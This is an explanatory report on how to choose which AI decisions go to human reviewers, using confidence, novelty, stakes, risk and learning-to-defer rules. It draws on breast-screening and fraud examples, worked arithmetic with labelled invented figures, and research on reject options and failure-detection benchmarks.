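# Sending AI decisions to human review: novelty, confidence and stakes as routing rules

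## The choice of which AI decisions a person should check

Many AI systems make far more decisions than people can check. An organisation that runs a fraud model, a content filter or a program that reads medical images therefore needs a routing rule (also called a triage policy) to choose which outputs a person checks. That person is called the reviewer, and may be a radiologist, a moderator or a planner who forecasts demand. The usual rule sends the reviewer the cases where the model is least confident. An alternative sends the cases least like the model's training data, on the argument that people add most there. Other rules select cases by how much harm a mistake would do, or by the model's estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong.

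Breast screening in England gives an idea of how much work human review can involve. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reported that 2.15 million women were screened in 2024/25 and 19,291 cancers were found, or 9.0 per 1,000. Two experts normally look at each woman's images, and a third expert or a panel settles disagreements. That makes at least 4.3 million readings a year, more than 99% of them for women in whom the programme finds no cancer. People who could do this reading are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* put the UK's shortage of consultant radiologists, across all kinds of imaging, at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts, and forecast that it would reach 40% by 2030 if nobody acts. The programme still uses two readers, but each second reading of a normal mammogram takes time that could go to scans waiting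 to be read elsewhere in the hospital.

Buying AI does not by itself reduce workload. Over half of UK radiology departments use AI to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. This is to be expected wherever a person still reads every image in full, because the software saves time only if some rule lets a reader skip something. If review capacity (the number of cases reviewers can handle in a given period) is a tenth of the caseload, then coverage (the share of cases the model decides without a person) has to be 90%. The cases must therefore be ranked to determine which ones a person reviews.

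### Four signals, and how they come apart

Confidence is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right, and uncertainty is its opposite. A mammogram with a faint shadow, which the model labels "no cancer" with 55% confidence, is a low-confidence case. A novelty score (or out-of-distribution score) measures how much an input differs from the training data. It should be high for an image from a type of machine that supplied no training images. Stakes are the harm that a wrong decision would do. For example, wrongly approving a £200,000 payment does more harm than wrongly approving a £20 one.

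Risk-based routing gives cases more human scrutiny the higher their predicted risk, which is the model's estimated probability of the harmful condition. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial that used this approach, with one radiologist reading each low-risk mammogram and two reading each high-risk one.

Four invented mammograms show how little the signals need to agree.

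| Mammogram | Predicted risk | Confidence | Novelty score | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful shadow, familiar machine | 50% | 50% | low | ordinary |
| Obvious tumour, familiar machine | 98% | 98% | low | high |
| Clean-looking image, unfamiliar machine | 2% | 98% | high | ordinary |
| Clean-looking image, woman's last routine invitation | 2% | 98% | low | high |

If a reviewer had time for only one image, a confidence rule would send the doubtful shadow, a risk rule the obvious tumour, and a novelty rule the image from the unfamiliar machine. Only a stakes rule would single out the woman having her last routine screen, because no later one would catch a miss.

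Risk and confidence are easy to confuse. With two possible answers and a predicted risk of p, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so risks of 2% and 98% both give 98% confidence. When risk is below 50%, higher risk means lower confidence, so reviewing the highest-risk cases first gives the same order as reviewing the least confident first. Most cases fall in this range when the condition is rare. The two rules differ on confident positives, which a risk rule sends to a person first and a confidence rule leaves to the model.

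Real designs combine routing signals, as in EDITH, a British trial with a target of 660,000 women. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), one arm of the trial sends low-risk images to one reader, high-risk images to two, and images with very high scores to arbitration. In every arm, two people read any image that the software cannot process because of breast implants or non-standard views. This is in effect a crude novelty rule that uses a fixed list of exceptions instead of a score.

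### How a model produces the two scores

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In a neural network classifier, the last layer produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one, then dividing each result by the total. For example, raw numbers of 4 for "no cancer" and 0 for "cancer" become 54.6 and 1, which gives probabilities of 98% and 2%. The usual confidence score is the highest class probability, here 98%.

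Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether the probability a model gives its top answer can identify wrong answers and inputs unlike the training data. The probability was useful for ranking examples, but they also reported its average for wrong answers and concluded that it is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to review will miss errors made with high confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a baseline that takes some effort to beat.

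Softmax can assign high confidence to wrong answers on strange inputs. It divides 100% among the listed classes, with no option for "none of these". The raw numbers are roughly weighted sums of the network's internal features, which are the numbers its earlier layers compute from an image. Doubling every feature changes raw numbers of 4 and 0 to 8 and 0, which raises confidence from 98% to 99.97%. An input can therefore get a higher confidence score because it lies far outside the training data.

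A novelty score uses the same internal features differently. Training images of one class tend to form a cluster in these features. One common method is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) considers alongside the highest class probability. It measures how far the new input lies from a cluster's centre, in units of the cluster's own spread. If z is the new input's feature list, μₖ the average for class k and Σ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, the squared distance is (z − μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μₖ), and the score is the smallest value over all classes. A gap of 5 counts for much more along a feature that normally varies by 1 than along one that varies by 10. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists alternatives, such as estimating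 how densely training examples fill the region around the input.

Novelty and confidence can also be combined into one score. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a study of fraud detection, uses a method that multiplies the raw score for each class by a density estimate before the softmax. If that estimate is 0.1 for an unfamiliar input, raw scores of 4 and 0 become 0.4 and 0, and confidence drops from 98% to 60%. An ordinary confidence rule might then send the case to a person.

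Neither score measures error directly. An image from a new machine may show a tumour that any model would catch. A distance in the model's features can reflect only the differences that those features preserve. If training left the network insensitive to some texture, the distance will be small even when an image's texture is strange.

### Mixed evidence and missing experience

A model can be uncertain because the evidence is mixed or because its training data contained nothing similar. Ruggieri and Pugnana use the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for randomness in the outcome and epistemic uncertainty for a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. This report calls them ambiguity and ignorance. An ambiguous case lies near the boundary between two classes, among many training examples of both, whereas a case of ignorance lies far from the training examples, on either side of the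 boundary.

Whether a human reviewer can help depends on why the model is uncertain. If half of a thousand earlier shadows like this one turned out to be cancer, a radiologist looking at the same image may do no better than the model, and another test would help more than another opinion. If the model has had no examples of this kind, a radiologist who has seen some may well do better. The highest class probability does not separate the two situations, because it can be 55% in either. As the arithmetic above shows, it can also be 98% when the model has had no such examples.

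"Novel" covers several situations too, and they make different demands on the reviewer.

When a case belongs to a class the model has never seen, such as a new kind of fault on a production line, any class the model picks is wrong because the right one is not on its list. When a case comes from a new subgroup, the right class is still on the list, but the same evidence may mean something different. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of a medical model that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. New imaging equipment changes how the same patient appears in the image. A person may barely notice a change in contrast that causes a model to make errors. According to ISRCTN, one of EDITH's aims is to compare accuracy across makes of mammography machine.

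Changes in the world are harder to detect. When fraudsters change tactics, their applications may look unusual, and a novelty score can flag them. But fraudsters may also copy the habits of honest customers. The inputs then look the same as before while the right answers have changed, so a score computed from inputs alone cannot detect the change. Somebody has to notice it from outcomes or the news.

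A known but rare condition could get a high or low novelty score. The model's list of classes includes it, but the training data has only a few examples, perhaps too few to form a proper cluster. The reviewer's advantage is least obvious in this case, because a disease that is rare in the data is usually rare in a radiologist's career as well.

### The broken leg

The case for human judgment in unusual situations goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts with simple formulas. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the book's best-known example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so its estimate stays at 90%, although anyone who knows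 about the injury would put the chance near zero.

Meehl mostly argued for formulas over clinical judgment. He accepted that a clinician might spot such exceptions, but insisted on checking the clinician's hit rate like anyone else's, and the hit rates favoured formulas. Recht cites a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and experts clearly did better in fewer than 6%.

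Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from scoring predictions on average. A forecaster can't distinguish cases with identical records using the data alone, so the best policy is to give them all the answer that was most often right before. If Glotz goes on 90% of Fridays, always predicting "he will go" is right 90% of the time. A forecaster with the same data who tries to guess the exceptions by predicting "he will stay home" on a random tenth of Fridays is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To beat the formula, a person needs information that is not in the record.

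People sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives business equivalents of the broken leg, such as a planner who knows of a supply shortage or a planned promotion that is not in the sales history. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes more generally that even a very sophisticated algorithm may not replace people who have information missing from the training data. On this view, an expert who is less accurate than the formula on average may still improve its predictions.

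Meehl's broken-leg example most directly supports letting a person with relevant knowledge override the system, that is, change its output. Using it to support novelty routing requires a further premise, that people tend to have useful knowledge in cases whose *inputs* look strange. The broken leg is not in the data, so the model's inputs for this Friday look like those for every other Friday. Confidence is 90% and the novelty score is low, so neither confidence routing nor novelty routing would send the case to a person.

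That premise is plausible, and designers often just assume it. Pearson writes that human experts are better suited to unfamiliar cases because they can draw on broader context, and one of the thesis's two systems sends such cases straight to people. The other system estimates whether the model or a particular expert is more likely to be right, which is called learning to defer. As a case gets less familiar, its estimate of the expert's accuracy moves towards that expert's average over past cases, so it in effect treats reviewers as about as good on unfamiliar cases as on ordinary ones. If reviewers also get worse on unfamiliar cases, their advantage over the model (the model's chance of error minus theirs) could be small or negative.

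### Calibration

Another difficulty is how well reviewers can tell when they are right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and either is possible without the other. If screening found every cancer, a program that answered "no cancer, 99.1% confident" for every woman screened in England would be right about 99.1% of the time. It would be accurate and almost perfectly calibrated, but useless, because it would miss every cancer and its identical confidence scores could not be used to choose which women's results a person should check.

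A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on unfamiliar cases. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, all at 95% confidence. It gets 941 of 980 familiar cases right, but only 9 of 20 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which matches its stated confidence. A confidence rule cannot pick out the 20 unfamiliar cases because they have the same score as the rest, and this is the best argument for using a novelty score.

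Reviewers can also be overconfident on unfamiliar cases. A radiologist who is right 60% of the time on images from an unfamiliar machine, but feels 90% sure, will override correct outputs and see little reason to ask a colleague. People may well be worst at judging their own reliability on hard cases, and a novelty rule would fill their queue with those cases.

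## Theory: when a review is worth its cost

The simplest theory of routing concerns a system that may decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and most later rules extend it or relax one of its assumptions.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of c. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class version with c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. The decision depends only on which range the probability falls in, so the system answers "yes" at both 0.88 and 0.96.

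Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the model refuses to answer at each level of tolerated error. Suppose an organisation raises the chance of error it will tolerate from 10% to 11%, and the model now answers 200 more cases. Each of those has about a 10.5% chance of being wrong, so the change adds about 21 errors. Adding up the errors from each such step, starting at a tolerance of zero, gives the total number of errors without checking any of the model's answers.

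All this depends on the model's probabilities being correct. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with the best strategy when the distribution of inputs and answers is known. In practice a model only estimates that distribution, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A model that is 98% confident about an image from an unfamiliar machine may have estimated that probability wrongly. Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every refusal, which makes sense only if whoever takes over does equally well on every case.

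### When the reviewer can be wrong too

Let s be the stakes, m the model's chance of error, h the reviewer's chance of error, and c the cost of a review. Leaving the case with the model costs s × m on average, while sending it to the reviewer costs s × h + c. A review is therefore worth its cost when

s × (m − h) > c

The difference m − h is the reviewer advantage. Setting h to zero and s to 1 recovers Chow's rule. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) also write the cost of consulting an expert as one constant times the expert's error plus another constant for the consultation.

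If a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £40, a review is worth paying for only when the reviewer's error rate is more than 4 percentage points lower than the model's. That holds if the reviewer errs 35% of the time and the model 40%, but not if the reviewer errs 3% of the time and the model 6%, even though review would then halve the number of errors.

Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewers rather than a price per review. They should rank cases by s × (m − h) and work down the list until capacity runs out or the product reaches zero. Ranking needs better estimates than Chow's rule does, because it uses the size of the advantage as well as which side of a threshold it falls on.

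*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) derives this ranking for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease diagnosed from photographs of the retina. It also lets the amount of human effort per case vary. When the algorithm takes over some photographs, the doctors it frees can give second and third opinions on the rest, which lowers h for those cases. The error rate was roughly 5.5% for doctors alone, 4% for the algorithm alone and 3.5% when the photographs were divided between them. So handing some cases back to doctors can reduce errors even when the algorithm is more accurate on average.

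The simple routing rules each use part of the formula.

| Rule | What it uses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the model's own estimate of m | h, s, and errors the model does not expect |
| Novelty | a sign that the model's estimate of m may be too low | the actual size of m, h and s |
| Stakes | s | m and h |
| Risk | the chance of the harmful condition, which is the estimate of m when the model answers "no" | h, and the harm of false alarms |
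| Learning to defer | estimates of m and h from past cases | s, unless the designer adds it |

### Ten thousand invented cases

An example with made-up numbers shows how much these omissions can matter. A model handles 10,000 cases with equal stakes, and reviewers have time for 400. The model's confidence is about 60% on the ambiguous cases and at least 98% on the rest.

| Group | Cases | Model error | Reviewer error | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
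|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 9,000 | 1% | 3% | −2 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 600 | 40% | 35% | 5 |
| Unfamiliar, model wrongly confident | 300 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Harmlessly unfamiliar | 100 | 2% | 3% | −1 |

With no review, the model makes 90 + 240 + 90 + 2 = 422 errors. A confidence rule uses all 400 reviews on ambiguous cases, where each review avoids 0.05 errors, and the total falls to 402. A novelty rule sends all 400 unfamiliar cases to review. This avoids 30 errors in the group of 300 and adds one in the group of 100, for a total of 393. Ranking by reviewer advantage sends the group of 300 and then 100 of the ambiguous cases, for a total of 387.

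The order changes if reviewers do worse on unfamiliar cases than assumed in the table. The last column below shows the results if they get 35% of the 300 wrong.

| Rule | Expected errors, reviewers err 20% on the 300 | Expected errors, reviewers err 35% on the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 422 | 422 |
| Confidence | 402 | 402 |
| Novelty | 393 | 438 |
| Reviewer advantage | 387 | 402 |

Novelty routing is now worse than no review. It loses its lead over confidence routing once reviewers err on more than 23% of the 300 cases, only three points above the 20% originally assumed, and it becomes worse than no review once they err on more than about 29.7%. The case for novelty routing therefore depends on reviewers' error rate on such cases, which few organisations have measured.

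Reviewing more cases can increase errors, even when reviewers have time for all of them. If they decided all 10,000 cases, they would make 543 errors, because their extra mistakes on the 9,000 clear cases would outweigh the errors they prevent on the others. Total errors are lowest, at 362, when reviewers decide 900 cases and the AI decides the rest.

The 387 is the maximum for this capacity, since it assumes somebody knows m and h for each group. Novelty routing prevents 29 of the 35 avoidable errors without using either number, and confidence routing prevents 20. Real scores would do worse because they would not sort the groups so cleanly.

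### High stakes multiply the advantage

Sending the highest-stakes cases to a person increases expected harm if the model is more accurate on those cases. Suppose an error does 50 times the usual harm in 400 of the clear cases. The model's expected harm on those 400 is 400 × 1% × 50 = 200, and total expected harm with no review is 618. A stakes rule sends these cases to the reviewers, whose expected harm on them is 600, so the total rises to 1,018. Sending the 300 unfamiliar and 100 ambiguous cases instead would reduce the total from 618 to 583.

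High stakes multiply the reviewers' advantage over the AI, or their disadvantage if they err more often. If reviewers took special care over the 400 important cases and erred on only 0.5% of them, their advantage would be half a percentage point. Multiplied by 50, that is worth 0.25 per review, compared with 0.10 for the unfamiliar cases, so the important cases should go first. An organisation that wants people to handle its gravest decisions needs some evidence that they handle them better than the AI, or a way of working that ensures they do.

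Comparing error rates can hide a reviewer's advantage when some errors do more harm than others. A radiologist may err on 3% of clear mammograms and the model on only 1%, but if the radiologist's errors are mostly false alarms and the model's are mostly missed cancers, the radiologist may still do less harm. In such cases, the formula needs to use the expected harm from each kind of mistake instead of a single error rate.

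A planner may also consider an algorithm's mistakes worse than a doctor's. Raghu and colleagues account for this by applying a weight only to the algorithm's errors. A weight of 4 would make the algorithm's 1% error rate on clear cases equivalent to 4%, which is worse than the reviewer's 3%, so this kind of weight can reverse the decision. It has no effect where the algorithm makes no errors, which they found was the case for roughly 40% of their photographs.

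### Adding novelty to Chow's rule

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity, so theorists have handled novelty by adding a second source of inputs that the training data did not include.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, do this for selective classification, in which a model may decline a limited share of cases. Their cost function charges for three outcomes. With a and b as constants that the user's priorities determine, it is

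(1 − a − b) × (share of familiar cases that the model keeps and gets wrong) + a × (share of familiar cases that it rejects) + b × (share of unfamiliar cases that it keeps)

They prove that the best rule is to reject an input when

(1 − a − b) × (1 − p) + b × q > a

Here p is the highest class probability for a familiar input, and q is the input's likelihood under the unfamiliar source divided by its likelihood under the training source. The left side adds a penalty for ambiguity to a penalty for novelty. With a and b both 0.1, the rule rejects an input with q = 0 if confidence is below 87.5%. The threshold rises to about 94% at q = 0.5, and at q = 1 the rule rejects the input at any confidence. The rule reduces to a form of Chow's rule when b is zero and to a pure novelty rule when a + b is 1.

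The same paper proves that routing by confidence alone can do arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose a model can diagnose only diseases A and B, and a patient's symptoms imply a 0.9% chance of A, a 0.1% chance of B and a 99% chance of an unknown disease C. The model has to divide 100% between A and B, so its confidence in A is 90%. Its confidence would also be 90% for a patient who had no chance of having C and was nine times as likely to have A as B, so no confidence threshold can separate the two patients.

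The rule requires an estimate of q, which is hard to get because unfamiliar cases are missing from the data. Narasimhan and colleagues either use an existing novelty score or learn one from unlabelled inputs collected after deployment. How well such scores find errors has to be measured on benchmarks.

The cost function omits the reviewer, which is a larger gap when cases are routed to people. It assigns a rejection the same cost whether the case goes to a leading specialist or a tired trainee. It also counts as a failure every unfamiliar case that the model keeps, including the 100 harmless ones in the example above, which the model gets right 98% of the time.

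*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) reaches a rule of the same form. Its novelty term is proportional to the loss from answering an unfamiliar input minus the loss from rejecting it, and the paper assumes that answering is worse. If a rejected input goes to a person, the loss from rejecting it should include that person's mistakes. The difference between the two losses then becomes the reviewer's advantage on unfamiliar cases minus the cost of a review. If reviewers err on 35% of unfamiliar cases and the model errs on 30%, the difference is negative, and unfamiliarity becomes a reason to leave the case with the model. An organisation would therefore need to find out whether answering is worse than sending the case to a reviewer, which the theory of novelty rejection assumes.

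### Learning who is more likely to be right

Learning to defer takes the reviewer into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use past cases that have both the right answer and an expert's answer. They prove that, when all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best rule defers if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the highest class probability. This is the reviewer-advantage rule with s = 1 and c = 0. They also show how to include a review cost that varies by case.

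To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, "defer", besides its ordinary classes. Training always raises the output for the right class, and it also raises "defer" when the expert got the case right, so "defer" grows large where the expert does well. After training, a case goes to the expert if the "defer" output is higher than that of every class. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this procedure learns the best rule.

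Training the model and the router together also lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep, which helps most when the model is too simple to handle every case well. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model is of little use on the cases it has learned to hand over. If a team of fraud analysts is suddenly unavailable, nobody can decide those cases properly, and when the analysts are available, the model can't give them useful advice on those cases.

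Finding the best pair of model and router can be hard even in simple settings. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied linear models and routers, which each divide the inputs with a single flat boundary, in cases where some pair makes no errors. They proved that, if a conjecture most computer scientists accept is true, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss. Practical methods therefore use long computations or approximations.

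#### The size of the reviewer's advantage

A router may defer to the right party and still give a wrong estimate of how accurate that party is. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines the probability that the expert is correct, as implied by Mozannar and Sontag's method. If d is the softmax value of the "defer" output, the implied probability is d ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 1 when d exceeds one half. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others, the implied probability was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

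Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output to estimate the probability that the expert will be right, which always falls between 0 and 1. It cut the average gap between predicted and actual expert accuracy from 7.58% (after capping the impossible values at 1) to 3.01%, without reducing the system's overall accuracy. An inflated estimate may do no damage to a single decision to defer, but it matters much more when reviewers have limited time, because the cases with the most inflated estimates go to the front of the queue.

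#### No records where the cases are new

Getting the training data is the harder problem. Leitão and colleagues stress that learning to defer needs a human answer for every training case, but a fraud team reviews perhaps 5% of purchases. Those are usually the purchases where the model was least confident, so they are not a random sample, and filling in the missing human answers from the recorded ones fails when the two sets of cases differ. The correct labels are also hard to get. A company that declines a purchase never learns whether it was fraudulent, and in medicine the true label may require agreement among three or more radiologists, which is why Mozannar and colleagues call such data expensive.

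The 10,000 cases illustrate the effect on novel inputs. If the organisation has always routed by confidence, its records cover only ambiguous cases, where reviewers err 35% of the time. If it once had people review a random sample, its records give an average error of about 5.4%. Reviewers actually err on 20% of the 300 unfamiliar cases, but the organisation can't learn this from either set of records. The model's 98% confidence implies that its own error on those cases is 2%. A router that trusts these estimates compares 2% with 35% or 5.4%, and leaves the cases with the model either way. Learning to defer can therefore miss confident errors for the same reason that a confidence rule does. Pearson's fraud system falls back on each expert's average, which at least avoids wild extrapolation, but the average may be wrong for these cases.

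An organisation could measure reviewers' advantage over the model by sending them some unfamiliar cases at random and establishing the right answers independently, but this takes time. If reviewers and the model both decided all 300 cases, and their errors were unrelated, the measured advantage would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so a true advantage of 10 points would be barely distinguishable from zero. By the time the organisation had collected enough cases for a precise estimate, it could retrain the model on them, and such cases would no longer be novel.

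### What poor human calibration damages

In the formula, h is the reviewers' error rate, and their confidence does not appear. Suppose reviewers are right on 80% of the 300 unfamiliar cases but feel 95% sure of every answer, while the model is right on only 70%. The reviewers are badly calibrated, but sending them the cases still avoids 30 errors. To argue against routing hard cases to reviewers, one would therefore have to show that they are less accurate than the model on those cases, rather than that they misjudge their own reliability.

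Poor calibration causes errors after the case arrives if the workflow uses the reviewer's confidence. One natural design lets the more confident party decide. The model reports 98% confidence and the reviewer 95%, so the model's answer always stands and review no longer prevents the 30 errors. Another design requires a second opinion when the first reviewer is less than 80% sure. Because reviewers report 95%, this never happens, although they get 60 of the 300 cases wrong.

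An organisation can correct some errors in reviewers' stated confidence. If a reviewer's "95% sure" answers have been right 80% of the time, and their "85% sure" answers 60% of the time, the organisation can convert the stated figures to those rates. But if the reviewer feels 95% sure of right and wrong answers alike, conversion won't help. Decisions about overrides and second opinions then need some other basis, such as past accuracy on that type of case or a fixed policy of double reading.

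The two effects interact when reviewers see the model's answer before giving theirs. In that case, h is the error rate of the whole procedure, including mistaken overrides, so poor calibration can raise it. The formula also treats h as fixed, but the mix of cases reviewers receive may change how they work.

### What a router cannot see

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove several limits on such arrangements. They call a person or model calibrated for a grouping of cases if the stated probability matches the true average within each group. This is easy to achieve with coarse groups. A forecaster who gives everyone the average risk is calibrated for a single group containing everyone, while a perfect forecaster would be calibrated even if each case were its own group.

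Nalisnick and colleagues first look at systems that merge a person's answer and a model's answer into one prediction. The person supplies only a label, so a radiologist who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure may both write "cancer". They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the merged prediction cannot be calibrated for the person's groups, because the label doesn't record how sure the person was. One popular method also double-counts evidence when the person and the model look at the same features. In tests with 28,997 human classifications of images, the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined result.

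Delegating the whole decision to one party avoids this loss, but the router must then choose the right party. If its estimates are calibrated for some grouping of cases, its choices are provably optimal exactly when that grouping is fine enough to separate the cases where the person is more likely to be right from all the others. In the example of 10,000 cases, a novelty score doesn't separate them. It puts the 300 and the 100 unfamiliar cases into one group with an average reviewer advantage of 7.25 points, so even a router with a perfect estimate of that average would send all 400 to review, including the 100 that it should leave to the AI.

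The requirement becomes impossible to meet when the person has information that the router lacks. Suppose a group of patients have images that look identical to the system, and the model is right 75% of the time. The radiologist has useful notes on one patient in five and is right 95% of the time for those patients, but only 60% of the time for the others. The router can use only the radiologist's average accuracy of 67%, so it leaves every case to the model. This loses four correct answers per 100 patients compared with sending the radiologist the patients who have useful notes. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. They conclude that combining the two predictions suits such situations better than delegation, although combining has its own flaws. This is a mathematical version of Meehl's broken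 leg, and it gives a reason to let people pull up cases themselves as well as review those the system sends.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which parts of a case to send. In their setting an AI system scores every aspect of a long document, a person scores a few, and a second model combines the scores to predict the final outcome. They prove that the best choice is the set of aspects whose human scores would explain the most about that outcome, given what the AI scores already explain. If the relationships are linear and the choice is the same for all documents, the value of asking about one aspect is

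(weight of the new information in predicting the outcome)² × (variance in the human score that the AI score does not explain)

A large gap between human and AI scores does not by itself justify a review. If the AI rates clarity exactly two points too high on every paper, subtracting two fixes the problem and a human review adds nothing. If it gives every paper a 6 for rigour while human scores vary widely around an average of 6, the average gap is zero, but the unexplained variance is large and a human review may help a lot. For routing individual cases, this suggests correcting the model's predictable errors first and saving reviewers for errors that nobody can predict from its output.

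Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. Human scores on three aspects predicted the average reviewer rating almost as well as human scores on all ten, with mean errors that differed by at most 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. The gap would probably be larger in live use, because a language model extracted the human scores from reviews that people had already written. The theory assumes human scores are correct, so an organisation cannot use it to find out when its reviewers are worse than the model. The linear rule picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a conference could list those three on its review form instead of running the rule each time.

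## Benchmarks: which scores find a model's errors

A useful score puts the model's wrong answers ahead of its right ones in the queue for review. Researchers test this on cases whose answers they already know. They rank the cases by the score, remove the worst-ranked, and measure the error rate among the rest. Plotting this error rate (risk) against the share of cases kept (coverage) at every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve.

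Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets two wrong. Each row below shows how a different score ranks the cases, from most trusted (1st) to least trusted (10th).

| Where the two errors rank | Error rate at 80% coverage | Area under the curve | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th and 10th | 0% | 3.1% | 1.0 |
| 5th and 6th | 25% | 14.9% | 0.5 |
| 1st and 10th | 12.5% | 30.3% | 0.5 |

The area under the curve is the average of the error rates at all ten coverage levels, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a random one.

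The test assumes a perfect reviewer because it counts every model error sent to review as a gain. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, choosing 400 for review by confidence sends 160 of the model's errors to reviewers, while choosing 400 by novelty sends 92. Routing by confidence therefore scores better on this test, but routing by novelty left fewer errors in total when reviewers did well on unfamiliar cases.

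### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs

Developers of novelty scores usually test them differently, by mixing the model's ordinary test images with images from another dataset and checking whether the score separates the two. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that this test ignores whether the model was right. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label an ape of a breed that was missing from its training data, so flagging that image would gain nothing. If it mistakes a familiar bear for an ape, the usual test rewards a score for not flagging the image.

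Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss all the errors on familiar ones. Among the 10,000 cases, such a detector would flag the 400 unfamiliar ones and miss 330 of the model's 422 errors.

### Plain confidence proved hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. The scores included the highest softmax probability, averages over 50 runs of a network with random parts switched off, a second network's prediction of how much probability the first gave to the right class, and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested these on wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers and everyday objects. The test images included familiar images, images that were blurred or otherwise corrupted, unseen subtypes of known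 classes, and entirely new classes.

None of the more elaborate methods beat the softmax baselines across this range. The table shows the area under the curve for one of the networks tested, a vision transformer trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-100. In the new-class rows, every new-class image that the model keeps counts as an error, and the familiar images it got wrong are left out.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
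|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, similar photographs (CIFAR-10) | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, other photographs (TinyImageNet) | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Feature distance helped only with some new classes. On wildlife-camera photos that included new kinds of animal, it did much worse than confidence (36.0% against 26.7%). Jaeger and colleagues also tested measures that are supposed to separate ignorance from ambiguity. The measure of ignorance showed no advantage on shifted images, where it should have done best.

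They also found that rounding can make a confidence score less useful. When a network is very sure of most answers, standard 32-bit precision may round many different confidences to exactly 1, so those answers can no longer be ranked. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. A team that routes by confidence could gain more from this fix than from a new method.

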